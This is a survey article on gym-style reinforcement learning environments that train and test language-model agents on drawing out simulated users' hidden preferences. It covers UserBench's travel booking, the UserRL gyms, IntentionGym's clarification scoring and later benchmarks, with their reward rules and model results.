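# Gym-style environments for training and evaluating agents on user needs

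## Gym environments, language agents and simulated users

A gym-style environment for user needs is a program in which a language model, called the agent, acts as an assistant and talks with a simulated user who has stated only part of what they want. The program stores the rest, such as a preference for direct flights or a detail missing from a vague request. The agent has to find out what the user needs and then act on it. After each of the agent's moves, the program returns a reply and a score. Researchers use these environments to compare existing models and to train new ones, since the scores can also serve as a training signal.

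A group led by Cheng Qian at Salesforce AI Research and the University of Illinois established the basic approach in two papers. *UserBench* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced a travel-booking environment. A few months later, *UserRL* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) grouped it with seven others and trained models on the collection.

### The loop an environment runs

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to make sequences of decisions from rewards. At any moment the environment is in some *state*. The agent receives an *observation*, which may show only part of the state, and chooses an *action*. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a *reward*, which is a number. The agent's *policy* is how it chooses actions given what it has observed, and an *episode* is one run from start to finish. Training adjusts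 the policy to increase the average total reward per episode.

The word "gym" comes from *OpenAI Gym* (2016), a software toolkit that gave a growing collection of such problems a common interface, so that researchers could run the same learning program on all of them. In its maintained successor, Gymnasium, an environment consists of two methods and two specifications (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, *Gymnasium*, 2024). `reset()` puts the environment in an initial state and returns the first observation. `step()`, the only method that moves the environment forward, takes an action and returns the next observation and the reward. The specifications define which actions are valid and what form observations take.

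Suppose an environment hides a rule that turns four numbers into one, and the rule happens to be "add them up". One episode could run like this:

```
reset()                     -> "Find the rule for four numbers."
step(try 1, 2, 3, 4)        -> 10                      reward 0
step(try 10, 0, 0, 5)       -> 15                      reward 0
step(fetch the test case)   -> 7, 7, 1, 1              reward 0
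step(answer 16)             -> correct, episode over   reward 1
```

The rule is part of the state, and the agent never observes it. The agent gets no reward for the two trials, although without them its answer would have been a guess. Deciding how much of the final reward to credit to those earlier steps is the credit assignment problem, which arises in every environment where the agent asks before it acts.

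The usual objective is the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀ is the reward for the first step and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. With γ = 0.8, the episode above is worth 0.8³, or 0.512. If the agent had trusted a single trial and answered one step sooner, the same correct answer would have been worth 0.64. Discounting therefore favors agents that reach the reward quickly, and sometimes agents that risk a wrong answer to do so.

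The formal model behind the interface is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which has a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution μ over starting states, a transition function T, a reward function R and an observation function O. In Towers and colleagues' mapping, `reset()` draws a state s from μ and returns an observation from O(s), while `step(a)` draws a new state s′ from T(s, a) and returns an observation from O(s′) together with the reward R(s, a, s′). A user's unspoken wishes can be modeled as a part of s that O leaves out.

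An episode can end by termination or truncation, which the older Gym did not clearly separate. It terminates when the agent has succeeded or failed and no further reward can follow, and it is truncated when time runs out before it reaches such a state. Learning methods that estimate future reward should set the estimate to zero after a termination, but should still estimate the remaining reward after a truncation. In a conversation, booking the right hotel would be a termination, while reaching the turn limit with half the user's wishes still unknown would be a truncation.

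When the agent is a language model, the model is the policy, and training changes its weights. In the UserRL gyms, each action is a whole message or tool call. An action and the environment's reply make up one *turn*, and the turns of an episode, in order, form its *trajectory*.

### What a user changes

UserBench, by Qian and colleagues, gives three reasons why people asking for help often haven't stated what would count as success. The first is underspecification, where people make a request before they have fully formed the goal behind it ("I need somewhere to stay in Lisbon next month"). The second is incrementality, where the goal takes shape during the conversation ("Now that I see the map, I'd rather be near the station"). The third is indirectness, where people soften or obscure what they want for social or strategic reasons. In UserBench, for example, a user who wants a direct flight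 says, "I always keep my schedule packed tight."

UserBench builds these traits into its environment. After `reset()`, the agent has the basic facts of a trip and the kinds of booking it has to make. The simulated user reveals a preference when the agent asks about the right aspect, or unprompted after a number of turns without progress, and always phrases it indirectly. This is much narrower than the definition of incrementality, because each scenario fixes the user's preferences in advance and the user cannot reconsider them after seeing the options. However, fixed preferences give the program a right answer against which to check the agent's choice.

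Recorded conversations cannot supply this user's replies, because each reply depends on what the agent has just asked. People could supply them, but not at the scale training requires. Qian and colleagues estimate that one UserRL training run calls the simulated user about four million times.

### Simulated users in older dialogue systems

Researchers who built telephone and kiosk assistants met the same difficulty decades ago. The first statistical user simulator, by Eckert and colleagues in 1997, predicted the user's next move only from the system's last one. *Neural User Simulation for Corpus-based Policy Optimisation for Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2018) points out that because the simulated user had no goal, one could not determine whether a conversation had succeeded, so the simulator was no use for training.

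The prevailing design gave the simulated user a hidden goal. *Agenda-Based User Simulation for Bootstrapping a POMDP Dialogue System* (Schatzmann, Thomson and colleagues, 2007) describes a user whose goal consists of constraints (a bar, serving beer, in the center of town) and requests (its name, address and phone number). The program turns the goal into an agenda, a stack of things still to communicate, and the user speaks by taking items off the top. If the system offers a wine bar, a correction goes on top of the stack and comes out next. The user and the system exchange coded acts such as `inform(drinks=beer)` rather than sentences. The group set the probabilities by hand because they had no data to fit.

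Their reward was 20 points for a successful conversation and minus 1 for every turn. Over 60,000 simulated dialogues, the average settled near 14 points, which is what a success after six turns would earn. When 40 people then tried the trained system, they completed 145 of 160 dialogues (90.6 percent), even though the speech recognizer got about three words in ten wrong. That is impressive transfer from a hand-made simulator, but the experimenters had given each person a specified venue to find in a fictitious town, so the trial did not test users who were unsure what they wanted. Eleven years later, the survey *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* (2018) still described the gap between simulated and human users as the major limitation of training this way.

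Language models made it possible to simulate users who write in ordinary sentences. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2023) assembled *LMRL Gym*, a set of eight text environments for testing reinforcement learning methods on language models. Five are games and puzzles (two kinds of navigation, Wordle, chess and chess endgames), and each tests several abilities reinforcement learning should provide, such as planning ahead or tracing a late reward back to an early move. The other three are dialogues. In Twenty Questions and Guess My City, the agent has to identify something its partner knows, and in Car Dealer it sells a car to a buyer with a budget and a bargaining style. For the two guessing games, the group collected a thousand conversations from GPT-3.5, trained two small GPT-2 models on them, one for each side, and used the pair to generate 100,000 more. The GPT-2 model that answers the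 questions then served as the environment.

Hiding information made every method worse. Scores are scaled so that 50 is the average of the training data and 100 is the maximum. An agent trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, scored 79.7 in a maze when it was given its position and 42.4 when it wasn't. In both guessing games, GPT-4 with a few examples in its prompt beat every trained agent, scoring 95.7 in Twenty Questions against 87.1 for the best of them. Abdulhai and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 did well there because a related model, GPT-3.5, had written the original conversations. If they are right, agents can score higher when they resemble the simulator. They also say that the benchmark is meant for comparing algorithms, not for measuring how well models talk with people.

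UserBench also gives the agent a conversational partner, but the partner is a customer with preferences to satisfy, whereas LMRL-Gym's partners were mostly opponents and quizmasters.

### One tool, eight gyms

UserRL divides each environment into a task and a user. The task is a small state machine that tracks what the agent has uncovered or solved, and fixed rules convert progress into rewards. A language model writes the user's replies. The agent interacts with both through a single tool, `interact_with_env`, which has two text fields. The `choice` field takes one of three values, and `content` contains the corresponding message, query or solution.

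An agent uses Action to speak to the user, Search to send a query to a backend, such as a database of hotels, and Answer to submit a solution for checking. Action is narrower here than in reinforcement learning, where all three operations count as actions. The operations work differently in different gyms. Search returns live web results in SearchGym, but in TauGym, a customer-service environment, it lists the tools that the agent may use. Answer in TauGym executes one of those tools, so an agent may need several Answers to finish a task.

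Qian and colleagues describe task completion in their gyms as "strictly rule-based", but their appendix shows that language models make many of the judgments behind the rewards. In IntentionGym, one call to a language model writes the user's reply without being given the list of details missing from the request. A second call is given the list and decides which details the agent's question has covered. Rules apply only after that, to look up the reward for each covered detail. In PersuadeGym, a single call both writes the user's reply and reports how far the user's opinion has moved. Models also judge guesses in TelepathyGym and retold stories in TurtleGym, and by default they grade answers in SearchGym. Only FunctionGym, whose hidden rule is arithmetic, computes every user response without a model. Setting the judge's temperature, which controls randomness, to zero keeps its judgments fairly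 stable from run to run, but a different judge could still give the same agent a different reward.

| Gym | What the agent has to find out | Operations | Training tasks | Test tasks | Use in the experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TravelGym | Preferences about flights, lodging, rental cars and restaurants | Action, Search, Answer | 925 | 471 | Training |
| IntentionGym | Details missing from a vague request | Action | 380 | 40 | Held out |
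| TauGym | Particulars of a retail or airline customer's request | Action, Search, Answer | 500 | 165 | Training |
| FunctionGym | A rule that maps four numbers to a result | Action, Search, Answer | 460 | 78 | Training |
| TelepathyGym | The person, animal, object or landmark the user has in mind | Action, Answer | 360 | 41 | Held out |
| TurtleGym | The true story behind a puzzling scene | Action, Answer | 423 | 48 | Training |
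| PersuadeGym | Which arguments will move a user with a firm opinion | Action | 378 | 42 | Training |
| SearchGym | The answer to a general-knowledge question | Search, Answer | 0 | 125 | Held out |

One sentence in the UserRL paper gives TurtleGym all three operations, but the paper's table and appendix describe only two, and Search would have nothing to retrieve there. In the paper, the training gyms are Travel, Turtle, Function, Tau and Persuade, and the held-out gyms are Intention, Telepathy and Search. The project page by Qian, Liu and colleagues, *UserRL*, instead lists PersuadeGym as held out. The paper is the safer guide because it describes the experiments in detail.

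Three of the eight gyms, TravelGym, IntentionGym and TauGym, hide a need in the everyday sense that a customer wants something and the agent has to draw it out. The three guessing games hide a fact that the user knows and would be glad for the agent to discover. In PersuadeGym, the agent pursues a goal that the user does not share, and in SearchGym, the user states the full question and the agent has to find the answer. TravelGym supplies 471 of the 1,010 test tasks, so it has nearly half the weight in an average taken over tasks.

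The common tool makes it easy to add a gym, but it also makes the held-out tests somewhat easier than the term suggests. A model trained on five gyms faces new purposes in the other three but already knows how to use the tool. An untrained model has to handle both at once, which can lower its score considerably. Qian and colleagues found that models did much worse in TauGym than on Tau-Bench, the benchmark it adapts, although only the interface had changed. GPT-4o scored 0.03 in TauGym, while the smaller GPT-4o-mini scored 0.21. The smaller model is unlikely to have been better with customers, so some of that gap probably reflects how well each model handled the tool.

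### General environment libraries

UserRL came with its own gyms and training setup. Other developers have been working on libraries that let any environment plug into any training system, most prominently OpenEnv. OpenEnv began in October 2025 as a joint project of Meta and Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets (PyTorchKR, *OpenEnv, AAIF 프로젝트로 합류*, 2026). In June 2026, Hugging Face announced that a committee of several organizations would coordinate it (*The Open Source Community is backing OpenEnv for Agentic RL*, 2026). On October 22, the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, began hosting the project.

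OpenEnv keeps `reset()` and `step()` from Gymnasium and adds `state()`. Each environment runs as a server in its own container, an isolated software package, and the training program contacts it over the network. The developers still label the library experimental. OpenEnv's *Environments* presents a selection of about three dozen ready-made environments, mostly for coding, games, web browsing and tool use. The selection includes one general chat environment and none of the eight UserRL gyms.

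Even with a shared interface, whoever builds the environment must choose the reward. PyTorchKR reports on an experiment in drawing a pelican on a bicycle, in which the small model Qwen3-1.7B raised its score for the bicycle's structure but never managed to draw the bird.

The entry closest to hidden user needs is a calendar environment built around Calendar Gym, by the company Turing. In the Agentic AI Foundation's *Training agents for real-world tasks with OpenEnv* (2026), the maintainers of the OpenEnv library report Turing's finding that agents succeeded about 90 percent of the time when a task named the calendar by its exact identifier, but about 40 percent when the same task described it in ordinary words.

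## Travel booking with preferences revealed bit by bit

UserBench's travel environment covers five kinds of booking, which Qian and colleagues call aspects: flights, hotels, apartments, rental cars and restaurants. Each task is a trip with two to four aspects, and the agent has to recommend one option for each aspect. UserRL includes the environment as TravelGym, with the same test tasks and scoring.

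### How a trip is built

The group wrote a catalog of 82 preferences, with 14 to 19 for each aspect. It also prepared 902 indirect ways of expressing them, an average of 11 per preference. Each hint must make the user's preference unmistakably clear without stating it outright. In one recorded conversation, a user who wants hotel parking says it is reassuring to know their car is well taken care of.

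A program draws preferences at random and combines them into trips. Each trip has a code whose digits give the number of preferences on each aspect. Travel-233 has three aspects, one with two preferences and two with three. The easiest trips are Travel-22 and Travel-2222, and the hardest are Travel-334, Travel-44 and Travel-444. Of the 471 test tasks, 118 are easy, 201 medium and 152 hard.

Every aspect of a trip has its own list of options, which GPT-4o generated under human supervision. In the standard setup the list has 18 entries:

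- Three are correct, meaning that they satisfy all the user's preferences for that booking. The cheapest of the three is the best option.
- Ten are wrong, because each violates at least one preference. A flight with a layover is wrong for a user who wants to fly direct.
- Five are noise, such as a flight that takes 1,000 hours and costs a million dollars.

The user mentions a limited budget in the opening message, so the agent knows that price matters. The relevant price includes any extras the user wants. For someone who wants business class, a $350 flight with a $150 upgrade costs $500, which may be more than the total for a flight with a higher fare and a cheaper upgrade.

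### How the environment responds

To see the options for an aspect, the agent has to search for it with the right details, such as the city and the dates. GPT-4o checks the request against the details stored with the task. If all the details match, the environment returns the whole list, with correct, wrong and noise options mixed together and unlabeled. If any are missing or wrong, it returns nothing. Every fifth search fails on purpose, to imitate unreliable tools.

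Searching again for the same aspect returns no new results. In one recorded conversation, DeepSeek-V3 tried to narrow a list of apartments by searching again for places with two or three bedrooms, and the environment referred it to the results it already had. The agent can narrow the list only by finding out what the user wants.

When the agent writes to the user, GPT-4o first sorts the message into one of four kinds, and the kind determines the reply.

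| Kind of message | Example | Reply | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific question about a preference the user has | Which model of car would you like? | A hint at that preference | 0.2 |
| Specific question where the user has no preference, or has already revealed it | Will you check a suitcase? | A fixed reply that there is no preference on this point | 0 |
| Vague question | Any preferences for the car? | A fixed request for a more concrete question | 0 |
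| Anything else | How many people are coming? | A short, neutral reply | 0 |

For the first kind, the classifier has to pick exactly one preference, even if the message touches on several. A second call to GPT-4o then writes a reply that hints at that preference. An agent therefore learns no more by packing ten questions into one message than by asking one good question.

The simulated user volunteers a hint about a randomly chosen remaining preference after three turns in a row without a question of the first kind. Qian and colleagues call this *passive elicitation*, and use *active elicitation* for cases where the agent's own question drew the preference out. The rule keeps conversations from stalling, but it also lets an agent learn something about the user without ever asking a useful question.

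The turn limit leaves little room for careful questioning. UserBench allows 20 turns, and a Travel-444 trip has 12 preferences. Three searches and three answers take up six turns, which leaves 14 for questions, so an agent that wants to hear every preference can ask only two questions that fail to reveal one. In the UserRL experiments, Qian and colleagues set the limit at 16 turns, which leaves ten questions for 12 preferences. On the hardest trips, even an agent that asks good questions therefore has to guess some of the preferences when it books.

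### Rewards and the final score

The agent recommends an option by submitting its ID, and fixed rules check it against the stored labels. The best option earns 1.0, either of the other two correct options earns 0.8, and the rest earn nothing. A valid search and a question that draws out a preference each earn 0.2. By default, wrong choices and wasted turns are not penalized.

The final score is the average value of the options booked for each aspect of the trip, so a trip with the best hotel and a correct but more expensive flight scores (1.0 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.9. The 0.2 rewards can guide training, and may or may not distort an agent's behavior, but they don't count toward this score.

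Qian and colleagues tested models in two settings. In the single-choice setting, the agent gets one attempt per aspect. In the multi-choice setting, it may submit several options, and the highest-scoring one counts.

A recorded conversation with Claude 4 Sonnet illustrates the rules. The Travel-444 task is to book a flight, a rental car and a restaurant for a trip from Los Angeles to New York.

| Turn | Operation | Content | Result | Reward |
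|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search | Flights on March 15 | Flight options | 0.2 |
| 2 | Search | Rental cars, March 15 to 20 | Car options | 0.2 |
| 3 | Search | Restaurants on March 17 | Restaurant options | 0.2 |
| 4 | Action | Connections, airlines, amenities and bags | A connecting flight is fine | 0.2 |
| 5 | Action | Airlines, bags and amenities | Too vague | 0 |
| 6 | Action | Checked suitcase or carry-on | No preference | 0 |
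| 7 | Action | Airlines to prefer or avoid | Likes United | 0.2 |
| 8 | Action | Shorter journey or lower price | Dislikes long layovers | 0.2 |
| 9 | Answer | Flight F15 | Best option | 1.0 |

The turn rewards add up to 2.2, but the final score would be 0.33 if the conversation ended here, because two of the three bookings are still open. Claude chose the flight after hearing only three of the user's four flight preferences. It still found the best option, perhaps because those preferences and the prices had already ruled out most of the others.

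The classifier was not very consistent in this conversation. On turn 4 it accepted a message with four questions, but on turn 5 it rejected a message with three similar questions as too vague. The rejected message included a question about airlines, and Claude earned a reward two turns later for asking about airlines alone. An agent's elicitation figures therefore depend partly on how GPT-4o classifies its questions.

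### How models did in July 2025

The first results covered 11 models that were current in mid-2025, seven of which appear below. The last two columns give the share of all preferences revealed during the conversation in the single-choice setting.

| Model | Single-choice score | Multi-choice score | Active elicitation | Active and passive elicitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.329 | 0.710 | 24.1% | 27.3% |
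| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.317 | 0.673 | 23.9% | 29.7% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.307 | 0.612 | 26.3% | 34.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.210 | 0.391 | 18.9% | 31.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.209 | 0.258 | 16.0% | 30.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.180 | 0.182 | 11.2% | 28.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.166 | 0.283 | 12.9% | 25.4% |

These scores are low. An agent that picked one of the 18 options at random for every booking would average 0.14, and one that ignored the obvious noise and guessed among the other 13 would average 0.20. Several models did no better than that, though some of them also lost points by failing to search properly and never seeing the options.

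In the single-choice setting, even the best models actively drew out fewer than 30 percent of preferences. Qian and colleagues report this as a general result, but Claude 4 Sonnet reached 30.7 percent in the multi-choice setting. The models were much better at searching than at asking. In the single-choice setting, 82 percent of GPT-4o's searches were valid, but only 28 percent of its messages to the user drew out a preference. This comparison somewhat understates how well the models ask, since a sensible question counts as a miss if the user has no preference on that point.

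Averaged over 11 models, the score falls from 0.40 with several choices to 0.22 with one. Better knowledge of the user does not explain the higher scores with several choices. GPT-4o more than doubled its score in that setting while its active elicitation fell from 24 to 13 percent. A larger share of its messages to the user addressed a preference (38 percent, up from 28), but it drew out fewer preferences overall and compensated by proposing more options. A real traveler could use a shortlist but would still have to choose from it.

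Trips became harder mainly when one booking had many preferences. Scores fell as preferences were added to a fixed number of bookings, and were higher when the same number of preferences was spread over more bookings. Qian and colleagues suggest that several preferences on one booking overload the model's reasoning. Simple arithmetic could account for at least part of the effect. If an agent has an even chance of learning any given preference, it will learn all of them a quarter of the time for a booking with two preferences, but only one time in 16 for a booking with four.

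More turns did not reliably help, and some models got worse. They repeated themselves or drifted off topic instead of asking about something new. Sampling several conversations for the same task raised the best score among them but left the average flat or slightly lower.

Qian and colleagues conclude that many models were guessing, but another of their experiments complicates that explanation. When they removed five of the ten wrong options from each list, GPT-4o gained 0.020, DeepSeek-V3 gained 0.027, and Qwen3-14B lost 0.015. An agent that ignored the noise options and guessed evenly among the rest should have gained about 0.125, so these models were not simply picking at random from the plausible options. They may have tended to pick particular wrong options that stayed on the list, or failed to submit a usable answer for many bookings.

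The group also measured how quickly models found a correct option, giving each correct answer a weight of 1/(i + 1), where i is the turn on which it first appears. Claude 4 Sonnet chose correctly for 32 percent of bookings, on average at turn 5.0, and had a weighted score of 0.038. Qwen3-8B chose correctly for 19 percent, on average at turn 2.0, and scored 0.039. By this measure, a small model that answers early is as good as a larger one that is right far more often. The measure is useful for spotting agents that waste time, but most travelers would surely accept three more questions to get a hotel they like.

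### Finding out preferences and using them

Qian and colleagues argue that learning a user's preferences and using them to choose well are different skills. Their main example is Claude 4 Sonnet, which learned the most preferences but came third in the single-choice setting. The example is weak because the top three scores lie within 0.022 of one another, and Claude found the single best option more often than GPT-4o, for 26 percent of bookings against 20 percent.

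The smaller Qwen3-8B ended its conversations with 28.9 percent of the preferences revealed, slightly more than GPT-4o's 27.3 percent, yet it scored little more than half as high. Most of what it learned came from hints the simulated user gave unprompted, but their source should not matter once they are in the conversation. The agent must still work out what each hint means, compare it with 18 options and add up the prices, and GPT-4o was apparently much better at this. GPT-4o may also have learned preferences that were more useful, since some rule out more options than others.

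*AcCoRD* (2026) later tried to improve how agents ask questions. It rebuilt UserBench trips with a wider range of preferences and compared an ordinary prompt with one that made the agent decide before every step whether to raise an uncertainty with the user. On travel tasks, the second prompt raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's messages per trip from 4.5 to 7.5, but its overall score only from 0.810 to 0.816. DeepSeek-V3.2 went from 4.7 messages to 8.4 and began running out of turns, so it finished only 57 percent of its trips instead of all of them. Asking more often was not enough, although the experiment does not show whether the extra questions were poor or the agents failed to use the answers.

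### What training changed

Training had a much larger effect than prompting. In UserRL, Qian and colleagues first trained small models on good example conversations and then used reinforcement learning in TravelGym and four other gyms. In TravelGym, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B improved from 0.141 to 0.509, and the trained Qwen3-8B reached 0.573. GPT-4o scored 0.364 in the same tests. Size alone had little effect, since the untrained Qwen3-32B scored only 0.172.

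Some of this gain probably comes from learning the environment. The training and test trips are different, but they draw on the same catalog of 82 preferences in 24 categories. With enough practice, a model can learn to ask about layovers and airlines for flights, and that the user will reject an open question. Those are good habits for a travel agent too, but the test does not measure how the model would do with a traveler whose preferences are not in the catalog. The published scores also cover only the final choices, so we can't tell from them whether the trained models got better at asking, choosing or both.

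Scores rose somewhat in 2026. *InfoPO* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-4B with extra credit for turns that brought in useful information. This raised the model's score from 0.277 to 0.589, compared with 0.538 for training with the UserRL method. Among the closed models tested without special training, Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.574 and GPT-4.1 scored 0.554.

Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *EAU*, reached the highest score among these papers, 0.615, in October with another trained Qwen3-4B. In their method, a coding agent watches the training run and adjusts the simulated user, rewards and settings along the way, while the test stays the same. With Qwen2.5-7B, however, the method had no advantage over ordinary PPO in TravelGym, scoring 0.595 to PPO's 0.596.

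A score of 0.615 means the agent picked a correct option for between 62 and 77 percent of bookings, depending on how often it found the cheapest one. That is far better than any result from July 2025 in the single-choice setting. However, scores from different papers are not directly comparable, since GPT-4o-mini scores 0.098 in the UserRL paper and 0.596 in the InfoPO paper. Neither of the 2026 papers tested the strongest models available late in the year, so their results do not show how hard TravelGym still is for frontier models.

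### Travelers who compromise, and requests from real ones

UserBench's traveler has a fixed list of wishes, and at least one option always satisfies all of them. Later environments loosen these assumptions. *GroupTravelBench* (2026) has 650 tasks in which several people travel together, each with their own table of likes and dislikes. *Behavior2Trip* (2026) has the agent infer preferences from a user's past behavior instead of asking.

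*AcCoRD* stays closest to the original, since it modifies UserBench's own trips. It keeps the ordinary hidden preferences and adds three other kinds:

- A *soft* preference is one the user can live without, so an option that misses it still earns between 0.3 and 0.7 of the credit.
- An *unachievable* preference rules out every option on the list. The agent has to tell the user so, and only then does the user offer a fallback, such as paying $200 for an upgrade instead of $150.
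- A *triggered* preference comes up only when the agent mentions the relevant feature. A traveler might not think about meals until the agent describes a flight that includes one.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, the strongest of the five models tested, booked everything on all 100 trips but satisfied every preference on only 21 percent of them, a demanding standard with about 11 preferences per trip. It scored 0.88 on ordinary hidden preferences and 0.93 on soft ones, where even a miss earns partial credit, but only 0.65 on triggered preferences and 0.61 on unachievable ones. The paper calls triggered preferences the hardest kind for all models, but in its travel results three of the five models, including Claude, did slightly worse on unachievable ones. Both kinds require the agent to tell the user something about what is available, so asking good questions is not enough. These are 2025 models, and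 newer ones may well do better.

*Beyond Itinerary Planning* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) introduces TravelBench, a benchmark that draws on four months of real queries to Amap, Alibaba's map service in China, instead of generated trips. Booking is only a small part of what people ask for there. They also want to find places, compare routes and check rules. The simulated user has a hidden profile that combines real preferences, generalized to protect privacy, with invented details such as family structure. The agent has ten tools, including flight search, route planning and weather forecasts.

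TravelBench also tests whether the agent asks questions at the right times. It has 500 requests that an agent can handle alone, 500 that call for a conversation and 100 that it cannot fulfill with the tools and information it has. To separate the first two groups, Cheng and colleagues ran GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash three times each on every solvable request. A request went into the conversation group if both models asked a follow-up question in all three runs. The rule is practical, but it treats two models' behavior as the standard for when a question is necessary.

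For the solvable requests, a language model grades each conversation from 1 to 5 on planning, use of information and presentation. In the conversation group, it also grades whether the agent's questions were worth asking. The final score is the average, rescaled to 0–100 and lowered for faulty tool calls. For the impossible requests, the agent only has to say immediately that it cannot help.

| Model | Requests needing conversation | Requests it can handle alone | Impossible requests | Overall |
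|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Plus | 62.6 | 82.6 | 83.7 | 76.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 71.3 | 73.8 | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 82.8 | 83.3 | 51.3 | 72.5 |
| Kimi-K2-0925 | 50.0 | 61.6 | 94.0 | 68.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 35.7 | 76.9 | 83.7 | 65.4 |

DeepSeek-R1 did well on its own but badly in conversation, a weakness that a test with fully specified requests would have missed. DeepSeek-V3.2 was the best at both kinds of solvable request but recognized only about half of the impossible ones. UserBench could not have revealed that problem because every trip in it has a correct answer.

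This realism makes the score less certain. UserBench can check a hotel against a list of preferences, while TravelBench has a model grade the whole conversation. The grades seem reasonable, since on conversations the grader differed from human raters by 0.52 points on the five-point scale, and the raters differed from one another by 0.48. TravelBench stores about 200,000 genuine tool responses, but in four models' conversations these covered only 23 to 47 percent of calls, and a language model made up the rest from similar examples. When Cheng and colleagues switched to the live tools, the models' overall scores changed by about 0.3 points at most. The invented responses therefore hardly affect the ranking, although the grader might not notice false details because it cannot check facts such as whether a train really leaves at 9:40.

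## Clarifying vague requests

TravelGym covers one kind of task, while IntentionGym, another UserRL environment, covers many kinds of everyday requests, such as "Locate the best yoga class in my city". For each request, IntentionGym keeps a hidden list of missing details. The agent only has to ask about those details and doesn't have to carry out the request.

### Where the requests come from

Qian, He and colleagues (2024), in *Tell Me More!*, published the requests as a dataset called IN3, short for Intention-in-Interaction. GPT-4 wrote about 1,370 tasks, starting from examples by people. Human annotators, working from GPT-4's suggestions, then marked each task as vague or clear. For the vague ones they listed the missing details and rated how important each was:

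- **Level 3:** the agent can't fully carry out the task without it. For the yoga class, this is the city.
- **Level 2:** knowing it would help the user, but the agent could manage without it. This is what the user means by "best".
- **Level 1:** the detail is so minor or so general that the task can go ahead regardless.

A vague task has 3.6 missing details on average. In the training portion, 17 percent of these details are at level 3, 68 percent at level 2 and 15 percent at level 1, so most of the questions an agent should ask are helpful rather than essential. The lists of missing details depend on who wrote them, since each annotator handled their own batch of tasks. For "Find the latest research on diabetes treatment", the list has the type of diabetes, the aspect of treatment, the source and the publication date. Another annotator might have included whether the user is a patient or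 a doctor.

### How IntentionGym pays for a question

The model that plays the user in IntentionGym isn't given the list of missing details, so it can't reveal it. It generates plausible preferences during the conversation because the dataset doesn't contain any.

A separate model call checks the agent's question against the list, so a good question earns the same reward whether the user's reply is useful or evasive. If the agent asks about dates and the user also mentions business class, cabin class stays on the list, and the agent can earn the reward for it only by asking about something it already knows.

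A detail of high importance earns 1.0, one of medium importance 0.7 and one of low importance 0.4. To encourage focused questions, the program deducts 0.2 for each detail after the first that a question covers. A conversation's score is the sum of these rewards, so it can exceed 1. The yoga request has one high and one medium detail, so its maximum score is 1.7.

Another IN3 request is "Find the cheapest round-trip flights from New York to London next month." The annotators listed four missing details: the exact dates, preferred airlines or airports, the time of day and the cabin class. Suppose that the dates are of high importance, the time of day is low and the other two are medium, and that the program adds up the rewards for one question before making the deduction. A conversation could then go like this:

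| Turn | Question | Details covered | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Which dates would suit you? | Dates | 1.0 |
| 2 | Do you have a preferred airline and cabin class? | Airline, cabin class | 0.7 + 0.7 − 0.2 = 1.2 |
| 3 | Will you be traveling with children? | None | 0 |
| 4 | What time of day would you like to fly? | Time of day | 0.4 |

The total is 2.6, and the conversation ends because the list is empty. Four separate questions would have scored 2.8, and one long question about all four details would have scored 2.2. On this reading the deduction is mild, since even a detail of low importance adds 0.2 when the agent includes it in another question. A travel agent might well ask the question about children, but it scores zero because no annotator listed it. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that an insightful question and an irrelevant one can both score zero.

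### Scores before and after training

By the same arithmetic, an agent that asked about every detail separately would average roughly 2.5 to 2.7 on requests with IN3's usual mix. The models in the two papers that report results fall well short of that:

| Model | Results from | Untrained | After UserRL training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Qian and colleagues | 1.740 | 1.598 to 1.808 |
| Qwen3-8B | Qian and colleagues | – | 1.628 to 1.903 |
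| Qwen3-32B | Qian and colleagues | 1.830 | – |
| GPT-4o | Qian and colleagues | 1.898 | – |
| GPT-4o-mini | Qian and colleagues | 0.250 | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Kong and colleagues | 1.254 | 1.826 |
| Qwen3-4B | Kong and colleagues | 1.660 | 1.732 |
| GPT-4.1 | Kong and colleagues | 1.867 | – |
| GPT-4o-mini | Kong and colleagues | 1.277 | – |

IntentionGym is a held-out environment, so "training" here means training on the other gyms. The ranges cover four ways of turning rewards into a training signal. Three of the four left Qwen3-4B slightly or clearly worse at clarifying than before training. The best Qwen3-8B beat GPT-4o by only 0.005. Over the 40 test requests, that totals 0.2, which equals a single deduction for covering two details at once.

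Qwen2.5-7B gained far more, so training on other gyms can help a model that starts out badly. Kong and colleagues raised its score slightly further, to 1.892, by giving extra credit for informative turns. Most of the trained models and the stronger untrained ones score between 1.7 and 1.9, so it is hard to tell them apart in this gym. The two papers report very different results for GPT-4o-mini, as they do in TravelGym. Their setups differ partly in the simulated user, which Qian and colleagues ran with GPT-4o and Kong and colleagues ran with GPT-4o-mini.

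### Paying for the product instead

None of these scores measure whether the agent's questions would have led to a better result. ColBench, the benchmark in *SWEET-RL* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), instead rewards the agent only for the finished product.

In its main task, the agent has to write a Python function of up to 50 lines. It starts with a general description and the function's signature, and has up to ten rounds of conversation with a simulated user to find out the rest, such as what to do in unusual cases. The simulated user sees the reference code and explains it in words, but doesn't write code. A program runs ten hidden tests on the agent's function. The reward is 1 if the function passes them all and 0 otherwise, and there is no reward for asking questions. In the other task, the agent designs a web page. The simulated user compares each draft with a reference page and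 describes the differences, and the score measures how similar the final page looks to the reference.

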